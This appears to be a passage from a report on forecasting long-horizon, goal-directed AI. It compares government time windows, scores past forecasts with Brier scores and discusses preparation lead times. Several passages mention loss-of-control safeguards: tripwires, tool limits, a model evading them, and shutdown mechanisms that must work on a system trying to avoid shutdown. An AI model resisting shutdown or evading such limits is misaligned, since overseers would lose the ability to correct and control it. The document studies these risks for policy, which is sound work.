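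The summary of the British frontier AI paper briefly mentions existential risk as unlikely. Readers at least learn that some experts take the risk seriously and what would have to happen for it to occur. But the summary gives a misleading impression of the paper, which has a whole section on the risk and two scenarios in which highly autonomous AI plays a large part.

The American council also recommended monitoring, which lets a government act later without choosing a date now. It asked researchers how officials would recognise that general AI was getting closer. Some suggested watching for a single system that could do broader and less structured work, such as a robot that cleans a house as well as a person does. Others would look for a single method that replaced several specialised ones. A third group would watch for technical breakthroughs, above all in transfer learning, in which a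 system uses what it learned on one task to learn another faster. The council told its subcommittee to track such milestones, revise the list as expert opinion changed, and report regularly to senior officials.

None of these 2016 milestones measures how long a system can pursue a goal. The council also did not link them to any particular action, so its plan did not require anyone to respond when AI reached one. At least one had largely arrived by 2023, when the Government Office for Science described large models that developers routinely adapted to new tasks through transfer learning. An indicator works better if officials decide beforehand what they will do when it reaches a certain level. For long-horizon AI, they could agree to start inspections once an AI had completed a month-long project without help.

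The British office also found that monitoring lacked universally agreed metrics for the most dangerous abilities. METR's time horizon has since filled part of this gap for software tasks, but it does not measure whether a system would resist being switched off.

The tone had changed by the third AI100 report, Stanford HAI's *AI Goes Mainstream*, published on 10 November 2026. Infobae reports that Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford computer scientist, led the work. Smith (2026), in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*, lists the panel's twelve main findings. One is that risks once regarded as "pure science fiction" are now emerging. Another is that few people predicted where AI would be today, and that the next five years should be just as surprising if progress continues at the same pace.

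None of the twelve findings gives a date or a probability for AI with long-term goals. The panel answers the same standing questions as its predecessor, which makes the reports easier to compare. But a forecast of surprise is too vague to be proved wrong, unlike the first panel's statement about "self-sustaining long-term goals".

### The same belief over different windows

Some of these differences in tone would exist even if all the writers had identical beliefs about AI. Suppose an event has the same chance *p* of happening in every year in which it has not already happened. The chance that it happens within *n* years is

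$$P(n) = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

If long-horizon, goal-directed AI has a 3% chance of appearing each year, the chance that it appears is 14% over five years and 53% over 25. On the British intelligence scale, 14% is "highly unlikely" and 53% falls between "realistic possibility" and "likely". An expert could therefore use the same yearly estimate to write a calm report about the next five years and an alarming one about the next 25.

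The same 3% can be applied to the windows of real reports:

| Report | Approximate window | Chance at 3% a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| British report on generative AI (2023) | 2 years, to 2025 | 6% |
| British scenarios for frontier AI (2023) | 7 years, to 2030 | 19% |
| First AI100 report (2016) | 14 years, to 2030 | 35% |
| Letter with the American report (2016) | 20 years, to 2036 | 46% |

Someone who accepted the 3% estimate could have agreed with the first AI100 panel that machines with long-term goals were not "likely" in the near future, even if that meant 2030, but could not have signed the American letter, because 46% is far from "very unlikely". The window therefore explains only some of the scepticism in these reports. The council made a forecast about the next two decades, and someone who expected general AI by 2035 disagreed with it.

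Two reports can also use the same term when their writers disagree about how likely an event is. A 14% chance over two years implies about 7.3% a year, and a 14% chance over 25 years implies about 0.6% a year. Both are "highly unlikely" on the scale, although the first writer thinks the event is about twelve times as likely in any given year.

The yearly chance probably changes as a technology improves. Suppose it is 0.5% a year for five years, while agents are still unreliable, and 4% a year for the next twenty. The five-year figure is then only 2.5%, and the 25-year figure is 57%. A forecaster with these estimates would write an even less alarming five-year report than the one who assumed a constant chance, yet she is slightly more worried about the next 25 years. The yearly chance could also fall, if most of the danger comes in the next few years, before people have learned to control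 the technology. A reader cannot calculate a long-range forecast from a short-range one without knowing how its writer expected the yearly chance to change.

In LEAP's forecasts, a single panel's answers imply a chance of AGI of about 20% by 2039 but 40% by 2050. The same experts could therefore reasonably call AGI unlikely in a report on the 2030s and still consider it one of the most important possibilities of the century. Saeri and colleagues' Delphi study at least gave numbers for its five-year window, so readers could adjust for the window's length themselves.

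### The case for a short window

Writers who look only a few years ahead have better evidence because they can test existing systems, ask developers what they are building and extend current trends. The National Science and Technology Council cites a large review that found technology forecasts for more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin-flips. If that is right, extending a report's time window by two decades mostly adds guesses.

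Advice about the near future is also easier to use. An official can require companies to report hacking incidents this year, but can do little with a forecast that AI may pursue goals for months at a time sometime before 2050. The Government Office for Science argued that many future risks will be worse versions of present ones, so reducing present risks is good preparation. It thought focusing on unpredictable future risks while neglecting clear present ones would be inefficient.

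This argument works well for fraud, cyberattacks and biased decisions, because better security is useful whatever AI can do in 2040. It works less well for loss of control. The office's measures for that danger include tripwires that shut down a misaligned system, limits on the tools a model can use, and ways to stop it evading those limits. In 2016 these would have done little about most of the problems then visible, such as unfair lending or unsafe self-driving cars. The American council's claim that the right policies were "almost exactly the same" in either case was therefore too strong, although its proposal to fund research on longer-term risks partly made up for this.

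Another defence is that a government can repeat a short-window report. The AI100 panels report every five years, so something beyond the window in 2016 could be inside it by 2021 or 2026. Frequent reports can work well if the authorities can respond quickly once a danger enters the window.

### When preparation takes longer than the window

Researchers told the American council that major advances in computer science had often taken 15 years or more to get from the laboratory to industrial maturity. They were arguing for steady funding, but the delay also matters for safety. If people need a new scientific method to control long-horizon AI, and that method takes as long to develop, a five-year warning would be at least ten years too short.

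Suppose long-horizon, goal-directed AI will arrive in 2040 and a reliable way to control it takes ten years to develop, so the work has to begin by 2030. A government that publishes yearly reports with a five-year window would first read about the danger in 2035. Publishing more often would not help, because no report before 2035 would cover 2040. The government would need a window of at least ten years, plus the time needed to agree on the research and fund it.

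A short window also distorts estimates of a slow project's value. If the yearly chance is again a constant 3% and the research again takes ten years, the event has a 26% chance of happening before the research is finished, a 27% chance of happening in the following 15 years, and a 47% chance of not happening within 25 years. The research can help only in the second case, which an analyst with a 25-year window would count as a possible benefit. An analyst with a five-year window would count no benefit, because the research would still be unfinished when her window ended. She could therefore advise the government to cancel a worthwhile project even if all her probabilities were right.

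Defenders of short windows can argue that if major advances take 15 years to mature, officials who watch the laboratories should see goal-directed AI coming long before it is in wide use. This would be convincing if development were slow and public. In 2016 the National Science and Technology Council noted that most basic research was still being published, but warned that monitoring could become harder if competition made companies more secretive. Most of the leading researchers interviewed in 2025 expected developers to keep more of their advanced systems for internal use. The Government Office for Science was also concerned that risky abilities could develop faster than safeguards.

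Preparing early has drawbacks too. In the example, there is nearly an even chance that nobody will need the research within 25 years, and money spent on it cannot go towards protecting people from fraud today. Researchers might also spend a decade on controls for a type of AI that nobody builds. These drawbacks strongly favour starting with measures that are cheap or useful in several scenarios, but they do little to justify leaving the slow ones out of the report.

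A report could use different time windows for its evidence and its advice. It could limit detailed forecasts to the next five years, for which there is some evidence, and then estimate how long each possible measure would take to put in place. Rules on reporting large training runs might take two or three years. A shutdown mechanism that still works on a system trying to avoid shutdown could take far longer, and the experts consulted in Britain disagreed about whether anyone could build one.

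## How past forecasts turned out

A government that has to start work on safeguards ten years before it needs them must decide now whose forecasts to believe, and one guide is the forecasters' past accuracy. Nobody can yet score forecasts of long-horizon, goal-directed AI, but researchers have checked several sets of forecasts about narrower abilities, most of them one to six years ahead.

### Calibration and the Brier score

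The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own year-ahead predictions and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Judging whether this is a good record requires knowing how likely the forecasters thought each event was. People who predict only near-certainties are right nearly every time, while someone who makes bold predictions can be wrong half the time and still be worth listening to.

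Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance to each of 20 events and six of them happen, she is well calibrated at 30%. A well-calibrated forecaster can still be of little use. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't distinguish rainy days from dry ones.

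The Brier score also improves when a forecaster gives higher probabilities to the events that happen. It is the average squared difference between the forecasts and the outcomes (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so a perfect score is 0. Saying 50% every time scores 0.25, and picking probabilities at random scores about 0.33. The rain forecaster scores 0.21 without knowing anything about tomorrow's weather.

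A forecast from the 2016 round of ESPAI shows how the scoring works. The median answers gave AI a 10% chance of being able to write good Python code within three years, a 50% chance within ten and a 90% chance within 20. On a straight line between the first two points, the chance after five and a half years was

$$10\% + \frac{5.5-3}{10-3}\times 40\% \approx 24\%$$

Levermore (2023), a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, judged that AI had reached this milestone in time. The forecast probability was 0.24, so the penalty is (0.24 − 1)², or about 0.58. If AI had not reached the milestone in time, the penalty would have been about 0.06.

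### Tasks that researchers forecast in 2016

In February 2023, Levermore scored survey respondents' median forecasts for 32 narrow tasks. The survey counted a task as feasible if a leading laboratory could do it within a year, so he used the forecasts for the first five and a half years and allowed one more year for somebody to do the task publicly. He judged that AI could do 10 of the tasks, while the respondents' answers implied about nine.

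| Chance that respondents gave | Number of tasks | Tasks that AI could do, in Levermore's judgement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 10% | 4 | 0 |
| 10–49% | 20 | 6 |
| 50–89% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 |

The respondents look well calibrated, and Levermore gives them a Brier score of 0.21, which he considers fairly good. That seems generous, because someone who knew only that about nine tasks would become feasible, and gave all 32 the same 28% chance, would have scored 0.22. The respondents' forecasts score worse when shuffled at random among the tasks (about 0.27 on average, though Levermore's single shuffle gave 0.31), so they had some idea of which tasks would come first, but too little to improve much on the flat 28%.

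Researchers surveyed in 2016 expected too much of AI that acts and too little of AI that produces text, code and images. They gave at least even odds to four tasks that Levermore judged AI could not do: winning at StarCraft, winning at Angry Birds, mastering Atari games after 20 minutes of training, and folding laundry. All four require a system to choose a series of actions to reach a result. AI managed six tasks that respondents had given less than even odds, including writing Python, transcribing speech, making a video from a photograph and answering open-ended questions. Some of the four failures may only reflect a lack of interest, since Levermore looked for public results and companies had little reason to spend money on Angry Birds.

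The score depends heavily on borderline judgments about which tasks AI could do. Levermore's 90% confidence interval for the number of such tasks runs from 7 to 15. He rounds each forecast down to the nearest probability that respondents stated, so the Python task counts as 10%. Under this method, each 10% task reclassified from "not done" to "done" raises the score by 0.025. Two such changes would raise it to 0.26, which is worse than forecasting 50% for every task. OpenAI released GPT-4 a few weeks after he finished, and the copy of his post on the forum LessWrong, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, explains that counting GPT-4 would have gone against his criteria.

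Levermore also tested whether the respondents had the overall speed right. They would have scored 0.27 (0.26 in his summary) if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected every task 1.5 times sooner. Much of the gap between these scores and their actual score comes from his rounding. Drawing straight lines between the stated points instead gives about 0.22 for the actual forecasts, 0.23 for the slower version and 0.25 for the faster one. Thirty-two tasks are too few to rule out that researchers misjudged the pace of AI by a factor of 1.5 in either direction.

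Scoring the forecasts again now would be much more informative. Half the respondents gave at least even odds that 28 of the 32 tasks would be feasible by 2026, and linear interpolation between their answers implies that 18 or 19 should be feasible by now. The other half estimated probabilities for fixed years, the earliest of which was ten years ahead and has also arrived. For a song that reaches the top forty, one format produced a 50% chance within ten years and the other 27.5%. Scoring both sets would give the first direct evidence on which format yields better forecasts.

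### The tournament and the panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's participants did worse on AI. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in its 2022 tournament had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
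| --- | --- | --- |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| **Average** | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' penalty was 0.95 and the experts' was 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible. One surprise of this size proves little, since events with a 2.3% chance do happen, but four are harder to excuse. If the four outcomes were independent, the chance of all of them happening would be about 1 in 500 on the experts' figures and 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters'. They weren't independent, because one unforeseen advance in language models would raise scores on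 every test, so the forecasters made something closer to one large mistake than four separate ones.

The experts were not more accurate overall. Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. The experts' worse forecasts on green technology probably offset their better ones on AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, but the superforecasters had expected 32 times as much and the experts 60 times. Specialists in both fields expected faster progress than superforecasters did, so the AI experts' better forecasts may partly reflect a tendency among specialists to be optimistic about their own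 field.

Individual participants also did no better than two very simple rules, one that assumes no change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, with weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule. Many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen, which such rules predict well. The result gives some support to forecasters who extend METR's time horizons a year or two ahead. It does not support using the no-change rule to forecast goal-directed AI, because that rule would be correct every year before the technology arrives, however soon that is.

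Some early forecasts from LEAP, the institute's later panel, also appear too cautious. In its fourth wave, panellists forecast the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a changing set of competitive-programming problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025, reaching the 2030 figure more than four years early. Later sets of problems may be harder, but the institute says this result already guarantees that the final score used to judge the forecasts will be at least 33%. LEAP's forecasts of time horizons for the end of 2026 also look too cautious, though less so.

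### People who expected fast progress

The people in these studies mostly expected advanced AI to be decades away. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025), from the website AI Digest, reports on a survey about 2025 that 421 people answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. AI Digest had recruited most of them through its newsletter and social media. By contrast with the earlier groups, half of the respondents expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

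Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, written with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, compares their median forecasts with the results:

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
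| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The survey respondents were close on most benchmarks and more accurate than the tournament participants had been, but they were forecasting only a year ahead. OpenAI also announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and o3 had already raised the top scores to about 72% on SWE-bench Verified and 24% on FrontierMath. The respondents' largest benchmark error was on Cybench, where they underestimated the score by 20 percentage points. Some had expected companies to avoid reporting high scores because these would draw attention to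 a dangerous ability. On SWE-bench Verified, the forecast of 88% was too high. All the models that Epoch AI had run on it had together solved 87% of the problems, so a single model would have had to solve more problems than all of them combined.

Respondents made larger errors on questions other than the benchmarks. They overestimated public concern by a factor of about three and underestimated revenue by nearly half. The survey's starting figure for revenue was out of date, but Epoch AI calculates that even from the correct figure, the growth of two to three times a year that many respondents assumed would have led to at most $19.2 billion.

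The respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models are. They gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and 65% for autonomy, which covers abilities such as self-improvement and avoiding shutdown. All three ratings went up, so the forecasts had a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving each a 50% chance. Of these scored forecasts, the one about autonomy is the closest to goal-directed AI, but it only tests whether people can predict how a company will rate its own product.

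The AI Futures Project's own scenario, *AI 2027*, erred in the opposite direction, predicting faster progress than occurred. It describes a single path without probabilities, so it cannot be given a Brier score. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) instead compares the pace of actual progress with the scenario's and puts it at roughly 65%. That figure, which the project cited again in April, covers only measurable quantities.

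Their errors varied a great deal:

- **Software repairs:** the scenario had the best SWE-bench Verified score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the expected gain.
- **Revenue:** OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario.
- **Company value:** OpenAI was worth $500 billion in October 2025, a figure that the scenario's leading company had reached in June.
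- **Time horizons:** METR's 80% horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical path in the authors' model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error.

The 65% figure depends partly on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. The 65% comes from averaging within each category first, so that computing power does not dominate. The plain mean of the 15 is 75% and the median is 84%. The choice of method moves the implied date for fully automated coding by several months. The scenario puts that date around the start of 2027, about 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace it would take 32 months, until late 2027, and at 84% it would take 25 months, until spring 2027. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moves the 65% date to mid-2028. That was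 still earlier than the authors' own medians at the time, which were 2029 for Kokotajlo and the early 2030s for Lifland.

They also marked the scenario down because AI was speeding up AI research less than forecast. Most of this shortfall came from a downward revision of the starting point. After publication, METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took longer with AI tools than without them, and the authors lowered their estimate of the speedup in early 2025. In reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project conceded that this arguably makes the grade too harsh.

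The end of 2026 is a harder test because progress accelerates in the scenario. In a typical path from the authors' original model, the 80% time horizon reaches about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by then. To get there from the three hours that METR reported in May, the horizon would have to double about every six weeks. Real progress could therefore nearly match the forecast one year and fall far behind it the next, even if the forecast's assumptions stayed the same.

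### Older predictions of human-level AI

People were predicting human-level AI long before anyone scored the predictions. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 95 of them in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2015). Sarma and colleagues report that Armstrong and Sotala found the experts' forecasts "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions". They also found that many predictions put the date 15 to 25 years after they were made. A date in that range is soon enough to interest an audience, but few people will remember the prediction by the time it arrives.

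This record is a limited test of present methods, because most of the early predictions were informal, had vague targets, and weren't tracked. A prediction can also resemble failed ones and still come true. But current forecasts have moved into the same range in how far ahead they look, which is uncomfortable. The 2042 date from ESPAI's 2024 round was 18 years ahead, and the LEAP experts' conditional date of 2050 is 24 years ahead.

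If researchers always thought, out of habit, that human-level AI was 20 years away, their predicted date would move one year later every year. Instead, ESPAI's date for HLMI moved from 2061 to 2042 over eight years, so respondents were reacting to something besides habit, whether evidence or the mood of their field.

### From a few years to a few decades

The 2022 tournament is the most direct check so far on whether people's short-range accuracy shows which long-range forecasts to trust, and there was no sign that it does. Participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of each long-term risk the institute examined. The most accurate quarter of participants had no distinctive view of the year 2100.

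Part of the reason is that people can agree about next year's benchmark scores but disagree about what they mean. In the 2025 survey, respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast about as accurately as those who expected it later. Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize, expects AGI to take decades. He and Lifland disagree less about how fast scores will rise than about whether high scores bring AGI much closer, and more benchmark results will not settle that.

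Even where two schools of thought do make different short-range forecasts, it can take a long time to tell who is right. Suppose that on a typical question about next year, people who expect goal-directed AI soon give a 60% chance and people who expect it late give 50%. If the first group is right, each question favours them on average by

$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.5} + 0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.5} \approx 0.020$$

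The odds between the two views reach ten to one when these amounts add up to ln 10, or about 2.3. That takes roughly 115 independent questions, and the tournament has resolved 38, on several subjects.

Forecasts for dates decades away have not yet resolved. Sarma and colleagues point out that AGI is a one-time event that has not happened, so nobody has a record of predicting it. A forecaster could be well calibrated on whether a model will score above 90% on a named benchmark but poorly calibrated on a vague question about 2050. Levermore looked for evidence on whether good short-range forecasters remain good over long periods and found none either way.

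Combining more forecasts does not remove errors that the forecasters have in common. Sarma and colleagues warn that AI companies and the forecasting community share social networks and incentives. If all the forecasters rely on the same misleading trend, the median of a thousand forecasts will be as wrong as the median of ten. The tournament forecasters' underestimates on four benchmarks are probably an example.

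Some forecasts also can't be scored because the measure they depend on changes first. OpenAI removed persuasion from its danger ratings in April 2025, so the 2025 survey's question about persuasion has no answer. If this can happen to a precisely worded question within four months, it is much more likely to happen to a question about AGI in 2050.

Benchmark tasks also differ from real work. Epoch AI notes that RE-Bench problems give quick feedback and rarely require doing several things at once, whereas real AI research involves millions of lines of code. Predicting the RE-Bench score exactly therefore doesn't show that a forecaster can predict when AI will run a research project. Revenue partly answers this objection, because customers pay for work they find useful, and AI companies' revenue grew faster than even the enthusiasts expected. But customers also pay for short tasks, so revenue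 doesn't measure how long the systems can pursue a goal.

There is still some reason to trust forecasts. Superforecasters and experts were far more accurate than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, so knowledge and practice help over three years. Levermore cites research by Philip Tetlock that suggests forecasting skill carries over between subjects, which makes it more likely, though far from certain, that it also carries over between time spans. Sarma and colleagues rate the movement of forecasts towards earlier dates as a robust signal because surveys, prediction markets and models built on computing trends all show it, but they give specific dates a low rating.

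Past forecasts do not support moving every long-range date earlier. The tournament participants and the LEAP panel underestimated AI, but the researchers of 2016 expected AI to manage about the right number of tasks, the enthusiasts of 2024 were close on most benchmarks, and *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred. An adjustment that corrected the superforecasters' dates would make Kokotajlo's less accurate.

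### Who checks the forecasters

Most of these scores come from people with a stake in them. The Forecasting Research Institute and the AI Futures Project scored their own tournament and scenario, respectively. Epoch AI developed FrontierMath, one of the benchmarks in the survey it helped to write up. Levermore scored a survey he had not run, but AI Impacts published his work on its site. The institute and the AI Futures Project both reported results that embarrassed them, which counts in their favour, but an outsider might have chosen different questions or averaged the results differently.

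Sarma and colleagues find the same weakness in the models that forecasters use to calculate dates. A single team or person usually builds each model, and independent researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce the results, look for coding errors or test other assumptions. The faulty curve in *AI 2027* shows why this matters, because progress that looks on schedule against the corrected curve is a third too slow against the published one.

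A forecaster can correctly predict a benchmark score that does not mean what she expected. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced o3's score. The version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta submitted to a public leaderboard was specially tuned and differed substantially from the one it released.

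Sarma and colleagues want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose future they predict. Their own review is an awkward case, because language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, three of the companies it discusses, drafted most of it. This is no reason to dismiss its criticisms, since readers can check them against other sources.

Forecasts can also change what they predict. A forecast that AGI will arrive soon attracts money and talented staff, which may bring AGI closer, or it may alarm governments into slowing it down. A forecast that AGI is far off may discourage investors or make officials complacent. Sarma and colleagues use the example of Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The semiconductor industry adopted it as a planning target, and Gordon Moore called it more or less self-fulfilling.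 Its accuracy over decades is therefore weaker evidence of foresight than it appears. The same is true on a smaller scale of forecasts about SWE-bench Verified, since some forecasters expected high scores because companies were training their models to do well on it.

Conditional forecasts would reduce this problem. Sarma and colleagues recommend asking how the dates would change under different investments or policies. An expert might give long-horizon AI a 50% chance of appearing by 2035 if governments leave development alone and 20% if they limit it. Officials could see right away what effect the expert expects limits to have, and researchers could later score the forecast whose condition was met.

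### Using forecasts that nobody can validate

AI Impacts accepts that its respondents' guesses are probably not reliable forecasts but gives two reasons for collecting them. First, the survey shows that some people who work on AI worry about an existential catastrophe, which people used to deny. Second, policy depends on guesses anyway. A government deciding whether to hurry a technology along or regulate it carefully has to guess the size of future benefits and harms, even if no minister states a probability. AI Impacts argues that the estimates of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision.

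The first reason is sound because it concerns what researchers believe, whether or not they are right. The second is more doubtful for dates. Experts forecast more accurately than the public over three years, but Armstrong and Sotala could not distinguish experts' predictions of human-level AI from anyone else's. Published estimates are at least open to criticism. A minister who privately assumes that such AI is 50 years away never has to defend the number, whereas AI Impacts publishes its questions, its answers and their spread, and others have found faults in all three.

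AI Impacts also says that the right response to its figures is often urgent, more dedicated analysis, and that people should be wary of acting on the exact numbers. An official who reads that researchers expect HLMI by 2042 could reasonably find out next how long the necessary safeguards would take to build. Planning to have them ready in 2041 would mean relying on the date far more than the record of such forecasts justifies.
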